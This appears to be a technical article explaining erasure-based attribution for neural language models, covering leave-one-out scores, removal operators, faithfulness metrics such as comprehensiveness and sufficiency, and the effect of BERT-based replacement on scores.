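# Erasing tokens to explain neural language models, and using the result as ground truth

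## Explaining a model's output by erasing part of its input

Erasure is a method for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on. A researcher removes or replaces one part, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If erasing the word "superb" from a film review switches the model's label from positive to negative, "superb" mattered to that label. Researchers also call this operation ablation or occlusion. The removal operator is the rule for what replaces the erased part, which can be nothing, a mask token, a vector of zeros or another word.

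Researchers use these measurements to explain the outputs of neural language models directly. They also use them as the reference, often called "ground truth", for checking explanation methods that need less computation.

### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network that works on one position at a time (*From Directions to Cones*, 2025). By the last layer, the vector at the position of "film" therefore also holds information about its neighbours. Erasing a word from the input removes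 all of its influence, including whatever it would have passed on to other positions.

The model then uses the final vector to score each candidate next token w. It multiplies the vector by a column of numbers belonging to w, and the result is w's raw score, called its logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes this as logit(w) = x · U(w), where x is the last-layer vector and U(w) is the column for w. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A classifier can work the same way, with a short list of labels in place of the vocabulary.

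The choice between logits and probabilities affects every measurement built on them, because the same change in logit can produce very different changes in probability. With two labels and the second label's logit fixed at 0, raising the first label's logit from 0 to 1 increases its probability from 50% to 73%, but raising that logit from 5 to 6 increases the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

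An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to one output. Some attribution methods use gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each input vector), and others use attention weights. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) collected 26 methods that simulate the removal of input features, and showed that they differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to track, and how to summarize the results. The results need summarizing because a text of d tokens has 2^d subsets, too many for a person to take in the model's output on each one.

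Erasure also tests whether a model uses information, because it changes the input and tracks the output. Another popular technique instead looks inside the model, training a second, small classifier to predict some property, such as tense, from the model's internal vectors. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, point out that the classifier's success does not prove that the model uses the information. They cite a study of machine translation in which such a classifier recovered the tense about 90% of the time, while only 79% of the translations had the correct tense.

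### The leave-one-out score

The simplest attribution by erasure takes one token away at a time. Let f(x) be the output on the full text x, for instance the logit of the predicted label. The leave-one-out score of token i is

f(x) − f(x with token i erased).

A positive score means that erasing the token lowered the output, so the token had been supporting it, while a negative score means that the output rose. When the model generates text instead of choosing a label, f is often the log-probability of a generated token, as in the definition of occlusion in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026).

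Erasing tokens one at a time takes one run of the model on the full text and one more for each token, so a text of 300 tokens takes 301 runs. Methods that need every subset of the tokens take far more computation, since even 20 tokens have more than a million subsets. Covert and colleagues note that only two kinds of summary need just one subset per feature: removing features one by one from the full input, and adding them one by one to an empty input. Erasure still takes much more computation than a gradient, which a single forward and backward pass yields for all tokens at once, and most of the interest in faster substitutes comes from this difference.

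Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the idea in 2008 for classifiers of any kind. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi applied the idea to sentences in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). They defined a word's omission score as one minus the cosine similarity between the network's vectors for the sentence with and without that word. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) extended erasure to single vector dimensions and hidden units.

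An invented example shows the arithmetic and where it goes wrong. Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the text "not bad" and produces one logit for "positive", with the logit for "negative" fixed at 0. Erasing a token here means deleting it, so there are four possible inputs.

| Text left in place | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 1 | 0.73 |
| "bad" | −2 | 0.12 |
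| "not" | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0.50 |

Erasing "not" lowers the logit from 1 to −2, so "not" gets a score of 3. Erasing "bad" lowers it from 1 to −0.5, so "bad" gets a score of 1.5. These scores sum to 4.5, but erasing both words lowers the logit only from 1 to 0, a change of 1. Scores for pairs of tokens measure this discrepancy. It arises here because "bad" alone greatly lowers the logit and "not" reverses that effect, so most of the score of 3 for "not" comes from the drop that "bad" causes when nothing negates it.

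The leave-one-out score for "bad" also looks odd, since 1.5 marks the word as evidence for a positive label. The score is correct as long as "not" stays in place. Adding "bad" to the empty text moves the logit from 0 to −2, so its add-one-in score is −2. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added, is the mean of these two scores, −0.25. All three scores come from the same four outputs with no measurement error, yet the leave-one-out score is positive and the other two are negative.

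Leave-one-out scores can also be too small. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, warns that hiding one variable at a time misses redundancies and disjunctions, where either of two inputs would be enough. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a confident "positive", then erasing one changes almost nothing, so both score near zero. The method does detect some interactions. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a classifier whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of three binary inputs equal 1. Hiding any one of the three drops the probability of the correct class from 1 to 0.5, while hiding an irrelevant fourth input does nothing. Each of the three therefore scores 0.5, even though none of them alone carries any information about the class. A token can thus get a nonzero score because of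 an interaction, but the score alone doesn't show whether the token also has a separate effect of its own.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge.

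Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with passages that human annotators marked as evidence doesn't measure faithfulness either, because annotators mark what a model ought to use. Improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about which tokens the model relied on.

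The remaining option is to test the model itself, most obviously by erasing tokens. Token scores rank tokens by how much they mattered to the decision, so erasing the top-ranked tokens should change the decision and erasing the bottom-ranked ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using such scores assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They report that this assumption is common in practice but don't endorse it. It fails for the "not bad" classifier, even though the input is only two words.

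### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

Language processing has its standard versions of these tests from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. The benchmark scores a model's rationale, the set of tokens put forward as the basis for its prediction, with two quantities. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its original prediction on the full text, and r for the rationale. Then

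comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x with r erased),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, since removing it should weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, since the rationale alone should keep the prediction nearly intact. The name "sufficiency" misleads many readers because the score measures how much the prediction weakens when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better.

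For "not bad" with "not" as the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 and sufficiency is 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. When the rationale is a single token, comprehensiveness is that token's leave-one-out score, measured in probabilities.

Most attribution methods score every token instead of choosing a set, so somebody has to decide how many tokens to select. DeYoung and colleagues do this in two ways. The first takes as many top-ranked tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The second erases the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the drops. The second method borrows from image classification, where *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes perturbing regions of an image, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and using the gap between the two resulting curves to measure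 the ranking's quality.

Plotting the output against the amount erased gives a deletion curve. If the ranking is good, the curve should fall early. On "not bad", erasing in the order of the leave-one-out scores moves the probability from 0.73 to 0.12, then to 0.50, which is this classifier's neutral output for empty text. Real curves can also rise after falling, and an average over the curve hides the rise.

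The results in *ERASER* show why the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters in practice. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the tokens by attention weights and by LIME, a method that runs the model on many perturbed copies of the text and fits a simple additive model to the outputs. Attention agreed better with the human annotators (0.417 against 0.280, on a measure where random scores reached 0.259). LIME had better comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random scores), so choosing between them by the human annotations would have meant choosing the one that did worse on this measure of faithfulness.

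LIME's lead, however, may come partly from its similarity to the test rather than from a better account of the model. LIME computes its scores by perturbing the text and recording how the output changes, and the test does much the same. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is still an open question, and they offer their two metrics as a starting point.

The metrics are still widely adopted, according to the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), and researchers have applied them to large language models under various names. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls them "disruption" and "recovery". The experimenters replace the vectors of either the top-ranked tokens or all the other tokens with zeros, then record the probability of the correct next token on models that include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using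 Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, one sentence after another, and treats a smaller area under the resulting deletion curve as more faithful.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines comprehensiveness as the share of erasures that change the predicted label, and sufficiency as the share of cases in which the model predicts the same label from the top-ranked tokens alone, so high sufficiency is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good, the reverse of *ERASER* on both metrics.

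All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model's output on a damaged text is informative about how it processed the intact one. We therefore need to ask separately what a change in the output after an erasure shows about the model, and when, if ever, that change is good enough evidence for judging other attribution and interaction methods.

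## Erasing single words, vector dimensions and hidden units

Most research on what neural text models encode measured correlations, and Belinkov and Glass suggested that it lacked a measure of causation. Erasure is one such measure. Li and colleagues applied it to three parts of a text model: single dimensions of the word vectors, single hidden units (the numbers a network computes between its input and its output) and whole words. They wanted an alternative to gradient scores, which they thought relied on too strong an assumption, that the output is a linear combination of the inputs. The small networks they studied are long obsolete, so their findings about particular architectures are now only of historical interest, but researchers still make the same measurement on current language models.

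### Vector dimensions and hidden units

Li and colleagues took word vectors of 50 numbers each from two programs, word2vec and GloVe, which learn a vector for every word from a large collection of text. On these vectors they trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units for eight tasks, among them tagging parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how often a word occurs on Wikipedia. They then set one dimension to zero in every input, left the trained weights alone, and measured the change in

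S = −log P,

where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. S is 0 when the network is certain of the correct label, and it grows as P falls. The importance of a dimension is the average, over all examples, of

(S − S_erased) / S.

With word2vec, some tasks shared important dimensions. Dimension 34, for instance, mattered both for identifying parts of speech and for grouping words into phrases. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 dominated instead. Importance spread over the other dimensions only when they removed both.

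| Dimensions available in training | Parts of speech (accuracy) | Names (accuracy) | Word shape (accuracy) | Word frequency (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.256 | 0.349 |
| All but 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.259 | 0.355 |
| All but 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.250 | 0.413 |

Erasing dimensions 26 and 31 together lowered accuracy on only one of the seven classification tasks, word shape, by 0.6 percentage points. The error on the eighth task, predicting word frequency, rose by 18%. This fits what the dimensions encode, since word frequency accounts for 55% of the variance in dimension 31 and 27% in dimension 26.

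Zeroing dimension 31 in a trained network measures how much that network relies on it, whereas removing the dimension before training measures whether a network could do without it. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on frequency because it is useful, but that other, redundant dimensions provided enough information once dimension 31 was removed. So a high importance score doesn't mean that the task requires the dimension. Some of the score may also come from replacing the value with zero, if zero is unusual for that dimension.

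The network for parts of speech depended heavily on a few input dimensions, but in the higher hidden layers importance was lower and more evenly spread. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the final decision is robust to a change in any one unit. Low scores for all the units of a layer don't make the layer unimportant, because erasing the whole layer would cut the output off from the input.

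### Words in film reviews

For whole words, Li and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences labeled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They compared three recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a vector after each word. These were a plain recurrent network (RNN); an LSTM, which adds gates that control how much of the old vector to keep; and a Bi-LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. Their accuracies were 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% respectively, and the last was state of the art at the time. Li and colleagues used the same importance formula, with a word in place of a dimension, and averaged each word's score over all test sentences that contain it.

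| Erased word | Bi-LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "masterpiece" | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| "greatest" | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| "worst" | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| "hated" | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| "disaster" | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Erasing sentiment words affected the Bi-LSTM most and usually affected the plain RNN least, although "hated" is an exception. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help a network focus on sentiment words.

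Some words had negative scores, meaning the network predicted the correct label better without them. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 with the Bi-LSTM in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive review, and "skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Li and colleagues used these words to diagnose errors and found several recurring causes. A sentiment word may describe the plot instead of the film, or the context may reverse its usual meaning. It may also appear in an ironic or hypothetical remark ("i should be enjoying this"), or in a concession, like "revelatory" in a review that begins by calling the film flat.

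Their lists also contain cases that none of these causes explains. "Captivating" scored −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", which has the label "positive". The five-point scale is a likely cause, since "captivating" may move the network towards "very positive", which counts as wrong here. One review in the RNN's list is just "brimful" and a full stop. The word's score of −0.86 compares the network's output on the review with its output on a bare full stop, and it's hard to see what that shows about how the network processed the word.

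Negative scores can expose errors in this way only because S refers to the correct label. If the Bi-LSTM called the "bonehead" comedy a bad film and S referred to that prediction instead, "bonehead" would receive a positive score because it supported the prediction.

### Why the scores reach 104

The printed formula cannot have produced these numbers. S and S_erased are both at least 0, so (S − S_erased)/S equals 1 − S_erased/S and never exceeds 1, yet "masterpiece" scored 104. With the opposite sign the formula becomes

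(S_erased − S) / S = S_erased/S − 1,

which has no upper limit and cannot fall below −1. The published scores fit this version, since the lowest in any of the lists is −0.93. The reported scores must therefore use the opposite sign from the printed formula.

Dividing by S is a more serious problem than the sign, because S is close to 0 whenever the network is confident. Three hypothetical erasures, calculated with the corrected sign, show the effect.

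| P before | P after | Fall in log P | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 103 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.5 |

The first erasure lowers log P about twice as much as the second but scores almost a hundred times higher. The third scores nine times as high as the second, even though it leaves the correct label with a probability of 90%. Averaging over sentences makes this worse. A sentence in which P falls from 0.999 to 0.35 scores about 1,048, and averaging it with nine sentences that score 1 gives 106. The 104 for "masterpiece" could therefore come from a few sentences for which the Bi-LSTM gave the correct label a probability close to 1 before erasure.

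Within a single sentence, the division doesn't change the ranking of words, because every word's score has the same denominator. It does affect comparisons between sentences, between words in different sentences, and between networks. The Bi-LSTM's high scores might mean that it relies more on sentiment words, as Li and colleagues propose, or only that it was more confident to begin with, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which. Positive and negative scores aren't comparable either. A score of −0.82 is far smaller in magnitude than 104, but it corresponds to a large improvement, such as a rise in P from 0.05 to 0.58.

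Some work still uses relative scores. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) removes the passages that an attribution method selected from a document, and treats a large relative change in the log-probability of the model's response as evidence that the method is reliable. If the response's probability was close to 1 before the removal, its log-probability was close to zero, so even a small absolute change can be a large relative one.

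### The smallest set of words that flips the label

Scores for single words don't show which words jointly determine a prediction. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. For a text e and a set of its words D, the problem is to

minimise |D| subject to label(e without D) ≠ label(e),

where the label is now the model's own prediction, right or wrong. In the earlier example of a review where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive label, the set has to contain both. The smallest set need not be unique. In the invented "not bad" classifier, deleting either word turns the prediction negative, so there are two smallest sets of one word each.

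Exact search means testing every single word, then every pair, and so on until the label changes. Li and colleagues worked with hotel reviews that average 120 words, and a text of that length has 190 million different sets of five words. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A second network, the policy, marks each word in the review to keep or remove, while the classifier stays fixed. If the label changes, the reward is 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of words removed, so it is 1 for one word and 0.1 for ten. Otherwise the reward is 0. Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for each switch between keeping and removing within a sentence, which favours contiguous phrases. This makes the results easier to read, but the policy may then remove a phrase of three words instead of two scattered ones, so the set it finds isn't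 always the smallest.

Li and colleagues drew the reviews from about 870,000 on TripAdvisor, where guests rate aspects of a hotel from 1 to 5. For each of four aspects (rooms, service, location and value), they kept the 50,000 reviews in which that aspect's rating differed most from the others, because otherwise a classifier could predict the rating for rooms from comments about the staff. They compared a Bi-LSTM with a memory network, which uses attention to select relevant words and sentences. In the paper's four sample reviews, the policy usually removed phrases about the aspect being rated. It had to remove more words to change the Bi-LSTM's prediction than the memory network's, and sometimes removed passages about other aspects.

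Li and colleagues read the memory network's neater sets as a sign that it is the better model. It was indeed more accurate (39.4% against 29.8% for rooms, for example), but neatness does not make a set a better explanation. If the Bi-LSTM did use remarks about the staff to rate the rooms, a faithful explanation has to include those remarks, however odd they look. Jacovi and Goldberg later described this difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Both classifiers were also weak. A linear classifier that used only single words beat the Bi-LSTM on all four aspects and the memory network on two.

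### Scoring a generated response

A sentiment classifier has five labels, but a generative model can produce any text, so experimenters must choose which output to track. They usually let the model respond once, then measure how probable that same response remains after an erasure. To do this, they feed the model the shortened prompt followed by the original response, and record the probability of each response token given everything before it. The logs of these probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole response.

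Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a source s, which can be a sentence, a paragraph or a document, as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s),

where R is the response, Q the question and C the full set of sources. This is the measurement of Li and colleagues with the corrected sign and without the division by S, and with the model's own response in place of the correct label. *Cited but Unused* (2026) calls this drop in likelihood the dominant approach to attributing a response to its context.

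Suppose a model answers "1997" with probability 0.9 when the prompt contains a sentence giving that year, and 0.6 when that sentence is removed. The score is log 0.9 − log 0.6, or about 0.41. This is small even if the model took the year from the sentence, because it could also supply the year from memory or from another passage. *Cited but Unused* measured how well such drops reveal whether a claim came from the supplied sources or from training. Across six models, leave-one-out scores ranked a random pair of cases correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score shows that the response didn't need the passage, but the model may still have used it.

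The length of the response also matters, because longer responses have more log-probabilities to add up. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) erase single words of the prompt and average the change in log-probability over the response's tokens. They study words for which the average change is at least 0.1 in either direction, which makes a 100-token response about 22,000 times more or less probable. But an average can hide a decisive change. If erasing a word affects only the number that answers the question, and cuts that number's probability to 2% of what it was, the average change over 100 tokens is just 0.04, below their threshold.

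Jiang and colleagues also discard the sign, because in their view a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. One of their experiments provides a modern counterpart to the negative importance of "bonehead". They asked each model whether its response depended on the influential words, then generated a new response while suppressing the most influential word that the model had labelled dispensable. They suppressed the word by setting to zero the vectors through which later tokens attend to it, rather than by deleting it. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. When they suppressed the most influential word regardless of how the model had labelled it, accuracy fell to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number in the problem.

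The size of this improvement is uncertain. With five randomly sampled responses to each of 300 problems, accuracy rose by 5.5 points instead of 8.9, and the three larger models gained only 1.1 to 1.5 points on average across five benchmarks. Li and colleagues could identify harmful words from their scores alone, because they scored words against the correct label. Jiang and colleagues score words against the model's own response. A word that leads the model to a wrong answer supports that response, so the sign of its score wouldn't distinguish it from a word that the model needs.

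A negative score can still be informative when it refers to the model's own response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares the erased token with an average over all the tokens that could have stood in its place, so a negative score means that the response would have been more probable with something else there. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a confused answer to a prompt with the headings "Passage" and "Question", and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score. Replacing that heading with "Sentence" produced a coherent answer. The study covers only seven prompts and models with under two billion parameters, but it uses negative scores much as Li and colleagues did to find errors.

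Other recent methods can't produce such a finding. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's whole distribution over responses with and without it, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) computes signed scores but sets the negative ones to zero, then divides each remaining score by their total. A passage counts as the source of the response if it receives at least an equal share. This division causes a problem like the one with S. If removing one passage lowers the log-probability by 0.01 and no other passage has a positive score, that passage receives a share of 1, although the response hardly depends on it.

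### The cost of long prompts

Scoring N sources takes N + 1 runs, each covering nearly the whole prompt. For sources of equal length, Liu and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with N(N − 1), so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples it. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, erasing each token in turn means processing about 100 million tokens, compared with about one million for erasing passages of 100 tokens. Researchers therefore often erase larger units. *TracLLM* (2025) splits long contexts into passages of 100 words by default. However, a passage's score doesn't show which of its words mattered.

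Part of the computation is redundant because, in most generative models, the vectors at a position depend only on that position and earlier ones. Erasing the fiftieth sentence, for example, leaves everything computed for the first forty-nine unchanged. Storing and reusing those results should halve the computation without changing the scores. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 times.

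Erasing internal components has the same difficulty. The present-day version of zeroing a hidden unit is activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces the output of one component and runs the rest of the model again. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* estimates that patching M components on a prompt of S tokens takes computation on the order of M × S², because each component needs its own run and the attention step in each run compares every position with every other. By the same reasoning, erasing every token of the prompt, one at a time, takes S runs, so the attention computation grows with the cube of the prompt's length.

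Methods that erase random combinations of passages many times are also slow. On three sets of long documents, *TracLLM* reports between 340 and 598 seconds for one such method with Qwen-2-7B, a fairly small model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) think computing exact scores for every token is likely to be intractable when the prompt is long, so in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* they estimate the scores from fewer runs.

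## What takes the place of an erased token

A leave-one-out score requires the model's output on a text with one token missing. But the model needs a complete sequence of vectors, so the experimenter has to either put something in the token's place or close the gap and shorten the text. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, point out that the output on the incomplete text therefore has no exact definition and every method has to approximate it.

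In the invented "not bad" classifier, deleting "not" lowered the logit from 1 to −2, which gave "not" a score of 3. Suppose that replacing "not" with a mask token gives a logit of −0.5, and replacing it with "very" gives −3. The score of "not" is then 1.5 with the mask token and 4 with "very". The scores differ because each compares "not bad" with a different alternative, so none of them is a measurement error. The effect of removing "not" is therefore defined only for a specified removal operator.

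Covert and colleagues set two conditions for an operator. When nothing is erased, the output must equal the model's ordinary output. The output must also not depend on what an erased value was, so "not bad" and "so bad" must give the same result once the first word is gone. Two kinds of method in their collection fail the second condition. Methods that blur part of a photograph leave large objects such as mountains visible. The version of LIME for tabular data draws a replacement that must differ from the original value, so the replacement still depends on it.

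### The operators in use

The table applies eight operators to the last word of "It's a masterpiece.", an example from Harbecke and Alt.

| Operator | Input to the model | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It's a.", one token shorter | Difference from a shorter text |
| Zero vector | Zeros instead of the word's vector | Difference from an input that matches no word |
| Padding or unknown-word token | A token with no particular meaning | Difference from a text with a filler |
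| Mask token | The token for a blank in fill-in-the-blank training | Difference from a text with a marked blank |
| Blocked attention | The full text, but other positions can't read this one | What other positions take from this one |
| Fixed vector | The same vector for every text, such as an average | What the word's own vector adds to a constant |
| Sampled word | "It's a failure." | Difference from one alternative text |
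| Average over likely words | "classic", "failure" and so on, weighted by probability | What the word adds to a guess from the rest of the text |

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) lists deletion and the unknown-word token as the two options for text. Of the eight options, only deletion changes the text's length. It moves every later token one position towards the start, and part of the score can come from that shift. Deletion also tends to break the grammar. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then change the classifier's output a lot, while deleting words from a negative review would not change it, whether or not the words express sentiment.

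"Zero" means different things in different papers. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky set numbers in a vector to zero, but in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), "zero" means entry zero in the vocabulary, which is the padding token, and its vector need not consist of zeros. Padding normally fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and a separate list, the attention mask, makes the model ignore it. If the experimenter inserts a padding token without changing the mask, the model processes it like a word. If the mask is changed too, the operation becomes a form of blocked attention.

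The mask token suits models trained with it. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to fill in blanks marked by this token. But the labeled texts later used to train a classifier built on BERT usually don't contain the token, so Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

Blocking attention leaves the text intact but prevents other positions from attending to the erased token. Jiang and colleagues suppressed influential words in roughly this way. The experimenter must also choose which positions to block. If only the last position is blocked, other positions can still attend to the token and may pass its information on.

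### Many attribution methods differ only in the operator

Many methods with different names are similar when compared on the three choices that Covert and colleagues distinguish (operator, output and summary). IME, QII, SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP all compute Shapley values of a model's prediction and differ only in the operator. For example, KernelSHAP replaces erased values with values from other inputs, whether or not they fit the remaining values, while the conditional form of SHAP uses only values that fit.

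Other pairs of methods differ in one of the other two choices, what they track and how they summarize it. Occlusion with zeros tracks the prediction. CXPlain also replaces features with zeros and uses the same summary, but it tracks the prediction's error against the correct label. LIME for images differs from occlusion mainly in its summary, an additive model. Covert and colleagues recombined the choices into more than 60 new methods.

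If two methods disagree about a token, the cause may be that they use different erasure operators, not that one describes the model better. Covert and colleagues argue that the only operator consistent with the standard axioms of probability is the one that averages the model's output over the values the erased features could take, given the features that remain.

### Averaging over likely words

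For text, this operator needs a language model to say which words could fill the gap. Write x₋ᵢ for the text without token i, and p(w | x₋ᵢ) for the probability that the language model gives to word w in that position. Then

f(x without token i) ≈ Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ with w in position i),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The attribution is f(x) minus this average. Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues published versions of the method in the same year, both with BERT as the language model.

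Harbecke and Alt sampled 100 replacements for each token and used the classifier's probabilities for f. In one of their examples, a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa correctly labels "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Of the operators they compared, only replacement by BERT gave "forced" a high score. Some of BERT's suggestions, such as "cold", kept the prediction negative, but others, such as "warm" and "beautiful", raised the averaged score by cutting the probability of the negative label to less than 0.1%. Deletion gave "forced" a low score because the remaining text, "familiar and thoroughly condescending", is still an insult, and the classifier still labels it as negative.

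Such differences are common. Harbecke and Alt correlated the averaged scores with deletion scores within each sentence. The mean correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging grammar. The low correlation for grammar makes sense because deleting a word often creates the kind of error the classifier looks for, while BERT's replacements mostly fit. The choice of operator therefore changes the explanation, but these correlations don't measure which explanation is more faithful. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

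Kim and colleagues attempted such an evaluation, averaging over possible replacements for the erased token. To save computation, they included only words to which BERT gave a probability above 0.00001. They measured differences in log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities. In their opening example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, a drop of about 2.5 in log-odds. Replacing it with "a" lowers it only to 0.977. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the strangeness of the padded input.

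On film reviews, words that annotators tagged as neutral received a mean score of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with padding. Averaging also gave "bit" a negative score in reviews that called a film a bit disappointing, since stronger words such as "very" could have stood there. Both results agree with human intuition, so they support the method's plausibility more than its faithfulness. To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues replaced the top-ranked words, up to 20% of the text, and computed the area under the deletion curve. Averaging had the lowest area, at 0.497 against 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for the unknown-word token, but the test took its replacement words from BERT, as averaging does.

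### When the language model restores the erased word

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this result. It also added plain deletion as an attribution method and a version of the test that deletes the top-ranked words, both of which Kim and colleagues had left out. The table gives the area under the curve on film reviews, where lower is better.

| How the test erases words | Averaging | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
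|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |

Averaging does best in the first test and worst in the second, and deletion does the opposite. Averaging also went from best to worst on a dataset of sentence pairs. Each method does best when the test erases tokens the same way the method does, so neither test shows which method describes the classifier better. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, since they also erase words in a particular way. Tests that retrain the classifier on erased texts avoid part of this problem, and in those tests averaging was never significantly better than deletion.

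They also object to averaging itself, because the original word is one of the words that could fill the gap, and often the most likely one. On three datasets, BERT ranked the erased word first 49%, 59% and 65% of the time, and in those cases it gave the word an average probability of at least 0.81. When this happens, the averaged output comes mostly from the unchanged text.

The arithmetic is simple. Let q be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, p the classifier's output on the original text, and p′ its average output with other words. The attribution, as a difference in probability, is

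p − [q·p + (1 − q)·p′] = (1 − q)(p − p′).

The rows describe an invented classifier with p = 0.95 and p′ = 0.05, so its answer depends entirely on the word. Only q changes between rows.

| q | Averaged output | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.810 | 6.87 |
| 0.81 | 0.779 | 0.171 | 2.43 |
| 0.9997 | 0.9497 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |

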